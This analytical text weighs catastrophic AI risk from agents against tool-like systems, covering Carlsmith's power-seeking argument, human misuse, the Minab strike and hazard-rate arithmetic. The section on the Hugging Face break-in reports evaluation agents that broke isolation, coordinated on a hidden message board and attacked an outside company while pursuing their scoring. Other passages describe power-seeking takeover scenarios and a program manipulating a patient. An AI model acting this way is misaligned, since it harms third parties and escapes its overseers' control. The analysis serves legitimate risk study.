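### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith turned the worry about power into an explicit argument with a probability for each step. The argument concerns APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It does agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. It has strategic awareness if those models represent fairly accurately what gaining power would achieve.

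Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true, and all the premises concern the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Needs agency? | Needs many deployed agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Yes, by definition | No |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | Yes | No |
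| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | Yes | No |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and collectively do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Yes | No, but numbers add to the risk |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | Yes | No, but numbers add to the risk |
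| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | No | No |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Agency in the table refers to how a system plans, which is separate from whether it is deployed as an agent. Carlsmith says that a system that can only answer questions may count as an agentic planner, and "deployment" includes influence that a system has because people follow its instructions. A chatbot with objectives of its own could therefore be an APS system in a tool-like deployment. A system that merely writes a business plan when asked does not qualify, unless it chose the plan to promote its own objectives. An agent that sorts invoices and has no understanding of power would be an agentic deployment but not an APS system. So the argument attributes the risk to a kind of model, and it supports worrying about agentic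 deployments only to the extent that such models end up in them or do more damage there.

Carlsmith points out that a single decision to deploy may add very little risk, but that small risks accumulate across many actors, some of them careless. Many uncoordinated systems seeking power could together cause a catastrophe that none of them would have caused alone. A single very capable system that copied itself widely might also cause one. None of the argument's premises includes the share of deployed systems that are agentic, so we can't use it to calculate how the 5% estimate would change if that share doubled.

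Critics have challenged nearly every step of this argument. On incentives, they can say that much valuable work does not need a strategic planner. Carlsmith gives translation and classifying proteins as examples, and his 20% chance that the incentives premise is false comes mainly from this possibility. Matteucci and colleagues argue that systems low in Property X could deliver most of the benefits of advanced AI, including new drugs, better diagnostics and fusion power. Yoshua Bengio has proposed building non-agentic AI for similar reasons. But Matteucci and colleagues also expect restrictions to hurt in areas such as military operations, financial planning and autonomous scientific discovery, where competitors would be especially reluctant to hold back. Carlsmith adds that planning may emerge as a by-product of training for other skills, whether developers want it or not.

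Carlsmith worries that people would deploy systems that perform well in every test but might seize power later. He agrees that systems that misbehave openly would stay in the laboratory, since companies would struggle to sell cleaning robots that killed cats. He compares the systems that worry him to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and might seize power if they got the chance. Somebody would still use the chimpanzees during a pandemic, because they would design vaccines in exchange for food.

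Carlsmith gives only a 40% chance that AI failures causing a trillion dollars of damage, which he equates with about six Hurricane Katrinas, would lead to the loss of human control. He puts it this low because early failures would alarm people, and governments might restrict or ban the systems responsible. The counterargument is that a warning helps only if people can fix what went wrong. If nobody knows how to make such systems safe at a competitive cost, and progress is fast, the failures could continue and get worse even though everyone can see them.

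The steps of the argument deserve more attention than the 5% figure. Carlsmith's low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. Rohin Shah, first author on the DeepMind paper about sources of harm, chose numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, according to the Alignment Newsletter. Treating APS systems as certain by 2070 and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers gives 7.9%. Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can also bias an estimate downward, because people hesitate to give any one premise a very high probability and because the catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false.

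Another gap in the argument that risk is concentrated in agents is that Carlsmith leaves out catastrophes that people bring about with the help of AI. Even if the estimate for power-seeking systems were exactly right, we could not infer from it what fraction of all catastrophic risk they account for.

### Slow harms from many agents

Chan and colleagues describe a harm that depends on how many agents are deployed. As systems become more agentic, companies and governments can delegate more to them, and each may judge that its own contribution to the loss of human control is too small to worry about. Together, these contributions could still leave people unable to govern themselves collectively, or leave a small group of developers and investors with most of the power. A long series of an agent's decisions is also harder to understand than a single decision, so citizens might not be able to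 find out why a policy was adopted.

One of their examples, though, suggests that tool-like systems can also cause widespread harm. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. The software recommended rents, which landlords could accept or reject. If the evidence is right, the harm came from many landlords following the same advice.

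Chan and colleagues could answer that agents will take on work that tools cannot, such as running a business. That would widen the range of decisions that people give up. But slow harm would then depend on how much people delegate, and they can delegate a decision by obeying a tool's recommendation as well as by letting an agent act for them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very hard test of hacking skill, and that each was supposed to work independently. OpenAI did not know at the time that the agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*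 (2026).

OpenAI asked outside investigators to study what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that 700 of them later took part in the attack. The attack lasted six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

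The incident is much better evidence than a simulation, since the victim was real. It fits the claim about unreviewed action, because the agents did the damage before anyone at OpenAI knew. It is also relevant to the claim about power. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. The agents gained access to somebody else's computers for that purpose, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts.

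This is only weak evidence that the agents had large ambitions. OpenAI had given them a hacking test, so their hacking is not surprising, and an interest in how a test is scored is very different from an interest in ruling the world. But the task did not call for an attack on an outside company, and hundreds of agents joined one. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

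The total number of agents is roughly known here, which is unusual. If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 90,000, then between about 0.8% and 3.5% of the agents joined the attack. But among those that used the message board, 58% did. An agent's behaviour probably depended on what it had read from the others, so an average over all the agents would be a poor guide to the next incident.

The agentic share is measured across customer deployments, so it would not count these agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Carlsmith called this possibility "unintentional deployment", in which a system that its developers meant to contain gains influence over the outside world anyway. If every OpenAI customer had used only chatbots that month, the measured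 agentic share would have been zero, but the same agents could still have broken into Hugging Face.

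## The argument that tool-like systems carry much of the risk

A tool-like system can do serious harm only if people act on its output. Those who think such systems carry much of the risk argue that people do so readily. Someone with a harmful goal can use a capable system to pursue it. Honest users can follow advice that nobody can check, and millions of them can get the same wrong or slanted answer. Institutions can also hand over their judgement to these systems so gradually that nobody decides to do it.

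### When a person supplies the goal

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking concerns APS systems, which plan toward objectives and understand how power would help them. One critic accepts the argument but points out that a human could supply the planning and understanding instead.

The critic starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, which works out that it can turn people into paperclips too. In the critic's version, the system is superb at optimising production but has little grasp of strategy, which makes it a "planning zombie". A person who wants power then does four things:

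1. They break their ambition into steps that suit the system's abilities.
2. They take over wherever the work needs strategic judgement.
3. They hide the operation from anyone who might interfere.
4. They run the system on a larger scale as their power grows.

Almost everyone else ends up dead or permanently powerless, as in Bostrom's version. In a more realistic example, an intelligence agency uses an AI with no goals of its own to break into foreign governments' networks and manipulate what their citizens read, while its officers decide when to strike and when to hide. The critic compares this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. The worm had no aims, and people planned the attack for years.

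These examples show that a catastrophe might happen without an APS system. They show less about tool-like deployments. An AI that breaks into networks with only occasional guidance takes a series of actions toward a goal, so it is an agentic deployment even if it understands nothing about power. The argument for worrying about tools requires a stricter example, in which the system only answers questions and a person does everything else.

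One objection is that a person and a tool together form an agent. The pair has the capability, planning and awareness that Carlsmith requires, so the critic seems only to have moved the agency from the AI to the pair. The critic replies that the difference still matters in practice. Police and treaties can restrain people, but nobody has a reliable way to stop a model from developing bad goals. People who direct an AI also have to communicate with it and with one another, which leaves evidence for investigators. And one person can direct only so many systems, a limit that doesn't apply to autonomous ones.

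The objection may be right about the pair, but it does not show how risk depends on the mix of deployments. The AI in the pair is still a chatbot, and a ban on agents would leave it in use. However, if human-led misuse is easier to detect and harder to scale up, as the critic replies, it is probably less dangerous than an autonomous system of the same ability.

The critic is unsure which danger is greater in the long run, but expects human-led misuse to arrive first because it requires less of the AI. This argument was more persuasive before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone ordering it. Those agents may not have had strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense, but any head start for human-led misuse has probably shrunk.

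Other objections concern whether the danger is new or existential. One is that pathogens and nuclear weapons are also dangerous in the wrong hands. The critic answers that AI could help with many kinds of attack at once and costs almost nothing to copy. The point about copying applies best to models that anyone can download, since a company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut people off. Another objection is that humanity might recover from a human-led disaster. The critic replies that recovery would be impossible if one ruler used AI to keep everyone else powerless permanently. This reply shows that such a catastrophe is possible, but not that it is likely.

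Solving alignment for autonomous agents would not necessarily solve misuse, because a model perfectly aligned with its user would do what a malicious user wanted. Even if it did, the critic thinks the solution could come too late.

### How much chatbots help attackers

*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin's report on catastrophes that people could cause with AI, identifies biological weapons and cyberattacks as the most worrying weapons in the near term, partly because software can do much of the work. Agents now do much of the hacking, so biological weapons are a better test of how dangerous AI advice alone can be.

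*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus. About 5% of those with access to language models completed the main sequence, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. That is four or five people in each group, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The novices with models did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. The models dated from mid-2025 and were much weaker than today's. The result is mildly reassuring about those models, but developers were not unreasonable to add safeguards in 2025.

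Even slight help from a chatbot could matter, because so many people have access to it. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Suppose that one in a million of them wants to cause mass deaths, and that a chatbot raises each person's yearly chance of success by 1 in 10,000. Those 700 people would carry out an extra 0.07 attacks a year, or about one every 14 years. Both rates are invented, and the real ones could be far lower or higher. The calculation also assumes that safeguards never stop anyone.

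Less spectacular misuse is already common. Criminals use AI-generated text, images and voices for scams, blackmail and fake intimate pictures, but Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how often this happens or how much damage it does. So nobody can say whether it does more harm than the accidents companies report with their agents.

### Advice that nobody can check

Karnofsky hoped that a tool would be safe because its user could read the plan and reject it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied in 2012 that a dangerous plan is still dangerous when a person carries it out, and that the user may be unable to recognize the danger.

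Yudkowsky thought reporting a plan to the user was much harder than Karnofsky suggested. If a player asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends moving a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, biologists may be unable to confirm the prediction by reading the sequence. They can test the protein in a laboratory before giving it to patients, but nobody can run a trial of a plan for a war.

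A designer could require the program to give explanations that people understand. But the program would then need some measure of a good explanation, and it would choose its words partly for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky repeats a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will certainly die soon, having predicted that this will drive the patient to suicide. The answer is accurate and meets the request, because the patient's death ends the disease at no cost. If the designer instead rewards the program for good outcomes, it may lie to the patient when a lie would lead to a better outcome.

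This worry applies only to programs that choose their words for the effect they will have. Google Maps does not, but chatbots do to some extent, because developers train them partly on which answers people prefer. This training is known to produce flattery. Yudkowsky claimed that making a planner safe would take much the same expertise as making an agent safe, since both need an accurate model of the world and of what people want. He did not claim that a planner would be as dangerous as an agent.

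The study of medical answers that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests that everyday advice can also do harm without superhuman planning. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 700 million users would include about a million such people every week. Many of them would presumably have been in distress anyway, so the figure measures how many vulnerable people are exposed to a chatbot's answers, not how many it has harmed. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death, which the company denies. A fair estimate of the harm would also have to subtract any cases in which a good answer saved someone's life.

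### The strike on a school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran is a well-documented case of people using an AI tool when lives depended on the result. On its first day, February 28, 2026, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that UN and Iranian officials put it at 168 or more.

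US planners had used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to Military Times, Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. It also uses Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications. Commanders decide what to strike, so this was a tool-like deployment, although an elaborate one. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

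The mistake began years earlier, in the intelligence records. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a program with no link to the official target database, which still listed the site as military in 2026.

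The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* summarises a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's internal investigation. Image specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target, and none of them corrected the wrong label. Some staff expected Maven to catch inconsistent or outdated intelligence. US Central Command had cut its team for limiting civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site.

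Palantir denies that its software was to blame. It says that nothing points to a fault in the software, and that supplying accurate data and spotting flaws in the intelligence were not its job, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, called the Bloomberg report wrong in October and said that "the likely cause is human error", according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. Palantir has an obvious interest in this account, but in March former military officials had already blamed the people who compile target lists, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. On this view, more AI might have saved the school, because comparing old and new satellite images, or even searching the internet, could have revealed it. The Pentagon had still not published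 its findings by late November.

The accounts conflict less than they seem to. If staff trusted Maven to catch old data, which it was not designed to do, then the software could have worked as intended and the error was human. But it was an error of over-reliance, which was possible only because staff had Maven to rely on.

It is much less clear how much the AI changed the outcome. The base was probably on a target list long before Maven ranked any targets, and a slower campaign might have hit the school too. Maven's most plausible contribution was speed. Sankar says one person can now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks, or 4,000 hours of work assuming 40-hour weeks. Much of the old work was surely routine, but some of it gave people time to question details such as a playground on a military base.

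The speed also weakens the critic's point that a person can direct only so many systems. In Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, Sankar credits soldiers and software, working as a team, with 2,000 strikes in 48 hours. People made the final decision on each target, but they could not have spent long on it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the results afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine decides.

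The link between a tool's output and deaths is more direct in an earlier strike. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 raid in Syria during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander ordered an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, who says they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. Shabibi also found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017. But the number of US strikes that used Maven is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise Maven caused.

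### The same answer for everyone

The wrong label in Minab led to the destruction of one school, but an error in a popular chatbot can reach everyone who asks the same question. Suppose a million people want to know whether two medicines are safe together. If they ask thousands of pharmacists, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 10,000 people get a wrong answer. If they all ask one model that has a 1% chance of having learned the wrong answer, the expected number is still 10,000, but the actual number is either zero or a million. If the model is wrong, about a hundred times as many people get a wrong answer as with the pharmacists, even though the model only answers questions.

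Real chatbots vary their answers and people use several of them, so the error would rarely be so uniform. A shared error is also easier to correct. One doctor who notices it can tell the developer, who can fix it for everybody much faster than anyone could retrain thousands of pharmacists. Shared advice is therefore most dangerous when the damage happens quickly or nobody recognises the error.

Slanted advice can be harder to correct, because the people who control the model may want the slant. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. If 20 million voters asked one chatbot about an election and its slant changed one vote in 200, it would change 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. Voters also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns, so the effect of a real chatbot might be much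 smaller than experiments suggest. But researchers can test a chatbot for slant only if it gives them the same answers it gives everyone else, so slant would be harder to detect in a chatbot that tailors its answers to each user.

In the worst case, a regime could use persuasion and surveillance to make itself permanent. Martin thinks this is unlikely, though he finds the effect of persuasion tools hard to analyse. In a milder case of shared advice, software that recommended rents to American landlords may already have cost tenants money.

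### Handing over judgement

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system trying to take it from them. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of that work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each step can look sensible, as when a company saves money by replacing its purchasing staff with AI and its competitors have to follow. The changes can also reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need many workers can still use their wealth to influence the law.

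Much of this depends on AI that works without people, so it is a worry more about agents than tools. A clerk who uses a tool still has a salary and can refuse, but may stop exercising judgement long before losing the job. In a benefits office, for example, each official might approve 300 AI recommendations a day. The official can reject any recommendation, but has about a minute and a half for each and must explain every rejection. After ten years, the office may employ nobody who has ever decided a case without the software. It could switch the software off, but would then have no good way of doing the work.

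Opinions differ on how bad this could get. Martin groups such failures under "decay", which he rates as highly plausible but low to moderate in severity, because he sees no obvious path from weakened institutions to an existential catastrophe, with the main exception that dangerous weapons might spread. He says these ratings rest on intuition. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could itself become a permanent catastrophe. The two sides disagree largely about whether people could go back to making their own judgements once they saw what they had lost. The benefits office could probably do so within a few years by training new officials. A whole country would find it harder, especially if rival countries kept using the software.

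### How researchers divided the probability

Even before ChatGPT existed, specialists in AI risk disagreed about whether catastrophe would come from runaway agents. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke et al., 2021) reports on a questionnaire sent in August 2020 to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several causes was.

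Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI. In one, a single hostile system takes over the world. In another, several systems take over together after training accidentally taught them to seek influence. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure until people permanently lose some of their influence. The other two scenarios were deliberate misuse of AI and a war that AI made catastrophic. The median answer for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%.

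The median respondent gave the three misaligned-AI scenarios a combined 50%, which leaves about half for everything else. Martin adds up the separate medians for war, misuse and "other" and gets around 40%. The figures differ because medians of separate answers need not add up to 100%, and the six medians here total between 70% and 82.5%.

Neither figure measures the share of risk that comes from tools. A war could involve autonomous weapons, and a recommender system that only orders a list could pursue an easily measured goal. The survey also defined a catastrophe due to AI very broadly. In a discussion of the survey, its organisers said they had meant the definition to include a nuclear war that better use of AI would have prevented.

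The respondents also disagreed widely. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and the median self-rated confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey is reasonable evidence that researchers in 2020 saw several routes to disaster, but we can't infer from it which route is most likely now.

### Which harms depend on agency

One way to sort these harms is to imagine that a person had to carry out every action an AI system proposed. Any harm that would then disappear depends on agentic deployment. Whether a harm also requires the AI to have its own goals is a separate question.

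| Harm | If a person had to carry out every action | Does the AI need its own goals? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database by mistake | Mostly prevented, if the person reads the command | No |
| A hijacked agent empties a bank account | Less likely, though the person could be fooled | No |
| A criminal uses AI to hack many targets | Slower and smaller | No |
| An AI system seeks power | Harder, but it could persuade people to act for it | Yes |
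| AI replaces workers until institutions no longer need people | Much slower | No |
| A novice gets help with a weapon | Unchanged | No |
| A patient follows harmful advice | Unchanged | No |
| Millions get the same slanted answer | Unchanged | No |
| Officials approve whatever the software recommends | Unchanged | No |

The last four harms can occur without autonomous AI, but agents could make some of them worse. For example, an attacker who can hand laboratory work to automated equipment no longer needs the practical skills that stopped most of the novices in the virus trial. A company that replaces its agents with tools will prevent some accidents, but its staff will have more recommendations to approve and may approve them without reading them.

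## How total risk changes with the share when failures are independent

As agents become more common, the total number of harmful incidents can rise or fall, depending on how often agents do harm compared with whatever they replace. Suppose that people use N AI deployments for a year and that a fraction s of them, the agentic share, are agents. Let a be the agents' hazard rate, in incidents per deployment per year, and let t be the tools' hazard rate. The expected number of incidents is

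R = N[s·a + (1 − s)·t].

Suppose there are a million deployments, and that agents cause one incident a year per 10,000 deployments while tools cause one per 100,000. Both rates are invented. Usage logs can show how often agents take risky actions, but a risky action doesn't always lead to an incident.

| Agentic share | Incidents from agents | Incidents from tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
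| 10% | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Raising the share of agents from 10% to 50% multiplies their number by five but the total number of incidents by less than three, because each new agent replaces a tool that also caused some incidents. The formula can be rewritten as R = N[t + s(a − t)], which shows that the total changes linearly with the share, here by 0.9 incidents per percentage point.

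Agents can cause most of the incidents even if they are safer than tools. Suppose their hazard rate were one per 200,000, half that of tools, and their share were 90%. They would cause 4.5 of the 5.5 expected incidents, but replacing them all with tools would raise the total to 10. The total rises with the agents' share if and only if a is greater than t.

The formula holds whether or not failures are independent, because averages still add up. Independence affects how far a particular year is likely to be from the average. When failures are rare and independent, the standard deviation of the number of incidents is about the square root of the mean. With 55 expected incidents it is about 7.4, so around 19 years in 20 would have between 40 and 70 incidents. If many agents share a model, a flaw in it could make one year far worse than the rest while leaving the average unchanged.

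### Mix and volume

The agentic share can fall while agents cause more incidents. Suppose, with the same invented rates, that the number of agents doubles from 100,000 to 200,000 while the number of deployments grows from 1 million to 4 million. The share halves, from 10% to 5%, but agents cause 20 incidents a year instead of 10, and tools cause 38 instead of 9. The total triples, from 19 to 58, although the average deployment causes about a quarter fewer incidents.

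The same share can also go with different totals. In the table, the share reached 50% because agents replaced tools. If people had kept all 900,000 tools and added 800,000 agents, the share would also be 50%, but with 99 incidents a year instead of 55.

Something similar seems to have happened with AI as a whole. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to construct an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. They built an index of incidents from public incident reports, lawsuits and company disclosures, and an index of use from spending and the numbers of users, messages and tokens. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew about 3.8-fold and use about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. By this measure, AI became much safer to use even though the total number of incidents rose.

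The 80% fall is a rough figure based on three yearly data points, and leaving out any one data source changes it to between 69% and 89%. Trout and colleagues suspect that public reports miss a growing proportion of incidents, which would make the fall look larger than it was. The index of use relies partly on tokens and spending, which give too much weight to long jobs. Both indexes mix chatbots with agents, so they cannot supply values for a and t. But the growth in total incidents is fairly robust, since they at least doubled whichever single source Trout and colleagues left out.

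### What a hazard rate leaves out

A count of incidents treats a deleted test file like a deleted customer database. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the formula that banks use for expected losses on loans. For a single agent,

expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity × reach.

If an agent takes T steps between reviews and each step is harmful with probability h, the chance that it does at least one harmful thing before anyone reviews its work is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Under this formula, which comes from Nagaraj and Lee, doubling T slightly less than doubles the chance, although they write that it more than doubles it.

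Severity is the size of the damage multiplied by the fraction that nobody can undo. That fraction is 1 minus the product of the chance that someone notices in time and the chance that they can then repair the damage. Reach, also called the blast radius, is what the agent has access to, such as records, accounts or money.

A hazard rate measures only the probability of a harmful action. Two agents might each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful action in a year (the figures here are invented). One edits code worth $200,000. A bad edit would ruin half of it, but backups would recover 98% of the loss. The other can make payments from an account holding $2 million. A bad payment would send away half the money, and the bank could recover only 40% of what was sent.

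- For the coding agent, expected harm is 0.0001 × (0.5 × 0.02) × $200,000 = $0.20 a year.
- For the payment agent, it is 0.0001 × (0.5 × 0.6) × $2,000,000 = $60 a year.

The payment agent's expected harm is 300 times as large, although the hazard rates are equal.

To measure total harm instead of incidents, we can multiply a and t by the average harm per incident of each kind. This could reverse the slope of the line. Even if agents caused incidents ten times as often as tools, total harm would fall as the agentic share rose if the average tool incident did more than ten times as much damage as the average agent incident. That might be true in a sector where tool-like incidents include strikes like the one on the school in Minab. It seems less likely in an office where people use chatbots to draft emails.

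Multiplying averages can also underestimate the risk from a single agent, because the three factors tend to rise together. An attacker who hijacks an agent makes harmful actions more likely, may hide the evidence so that nobody repairs the damage in time, and may gain access to more systems. Nagaraj and Lee simulated customer-service agents under occasional attack. The expected financial loss per session was $1,775, but multiplying the factors' averages gave $838. Attacks affected only 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. Nagaraj and Lee chose the simulation's parameters for illustration, so the direction of the error is more informative than its size.

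### When one failure is enough

Some harms do not add up in this way. Once someone has published instructions for a dangerous pathogen, a second leak of the same instructions changes little. What matters then is the chance of at least one failure. For n agents that each fail independently with probability p in a year, it follows from the formula applied earlier to the survey of out-of-scope agents:

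P = 1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

For an invented p of one in a million:

| Agents | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 5 million | 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

Halving a population of 100,000 would nearly halve the risk of a failure, from about 10% to 5%, but halving a population of 10 million would still leave a failure almost certain.

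The number of agents still matters when there are millions of them, because n and p affect the result almost entirely through their product. Making each of the 10 million agents twice as safe would reduce the chance of a failure about as little as removing half of them. Reducing that chance to 10% would require about 95 times fewer agents, agents about 95 times as safe, or some combination of the two. Halving n or p would still increase the average wait for the first failure from about five weeks to about ten, which could help if somebody was about to fix the problem.

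Nagaraj and Lee show that a failure rate that sounds low can be unacceptable over many sessions. In their simulation, human review could not reduce the chance of an irreversible catastrophic action below about 6.6 in 10,000 sessions. At a million sessions a year, that is about 660 such actions. They conclude that a company should make the action impossible, for example by denying the agent the permission required for it, rather than set a tolerable rate. An agent without that permission could still count as agentic, so a company could remove this risk without changing its agentic share.

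Developers can easily miss a failure this rare before they release a model. If each query has a one in a million chance of producing a dangerous answer, a test with 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. A popular model may receive billions of queries a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to extrapolate from small tests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful output, even if the model usually refused, and projected how the highest of these probabilities would grow with more queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

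Their version of the formula lets each query have its own probability:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Much of the risk came from the few queries with the highest probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports similar success in predicting the worst query in an unseen set. That experiment split one collection of 7,725 harmful prompts at random, so the unseen prompts closely resembled those used for the forecast. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later queries would resemble earlier ones, which may not hold if attackers adapt or people use the model in new ways.

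### A dangerous few

Agents, like queries, can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Suppose 1% of agents are 100 times as hazardous as the rest. For every 100 agents, the hazardous one contributes 100 units of risk and the other 99 contribute one unit each, so the hazardous 1% cause 100/199, or about half, of all agent incidents.

If the 100,000 agents from the first example had this pattern, the most hazardous 1,000 would cause about five incidents a year, and the other 99,000 would cause the other five. Switching off those 1,000 would halve the agents' incidents but lower the agentic share only from 10% to 9.9%. Switching off 1,000 agents at random would prevent about one incident every ten years.

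A regulator could not identify the dangerous agents just by checking which model they use. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that the same model can be harmless in a test environment, costly when it works on a company's live software, and catastrophic in finance. They simulated an insurer that charged all customers of one AI product the same premium. Customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per insured task, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000.

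*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) points to one fairly visible clue, whether an agent can write to a system such as a trading platform or only read data. Amount of use is another. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. In June 2026 the median OpenAI employee ran it for 2.5 hours a day, while an employee at the 99th percentile ran it for about 71 hours a day by having several agents work at once. If every hour were equally risky, the heavy user would cause about 28 times as many incidents as the median one, even though both would count as one agentic user.

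Nobody knows how unevenly the risk is spread across agents. Such estimates usually come from past insurance claims, but Xu and colleagues note that insurers do not yet have a claims history for losses caused by agents. If the risk is as concentrated as in the invented example, the agentic share will be a poor guide to total risk, because the total will depend mostly on a small minority of agents.

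### What the agent replaces

The tools' hazard rate is the right baseline only when an agent replaces someone using an AI tool. An agent may instead replace a clerk working alone or ordinary software, or do work that nobody did before. The change in expected incidents is the number of new agents times (a − b), where b is the hazard rate of whatever did the same work before. If that was a person using an AI tool, b has to include the person's mistakes as well as the tool's.

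Suppose a group of companies deploys 100,000 new agents, each with the hazard rate used above, one per 10,000. That rate and the others here are invented.

| What the agents replace | Agents | Incidents before | Incidents after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks who cause one incident per 5,000 | 40,000 | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| Ordinary software that causes one per million | 40,000 | 0.04 | 4 | +4 |
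| Nothing, because the work is new | 20,000 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Total | 100,000 | 8 | 10 | +2 |

The agents increase the total by two incidents, and they would have reduced it if the group had used them only to replace clerks. Counting only the agents' own incidents would put the increase at ten, and assuming that the agents had all replaced AI tools would put it at nine.

The comparison has to cover the same amount of work. If one agent does the work of ten clerks, the baseline is the number of incidents that all ten would have caused. The baseline for new work is not always zero, since leaving work undone can be harmful. For example, an agent that fixes security flaws nobody had time for may prevent more incidents than it causes.

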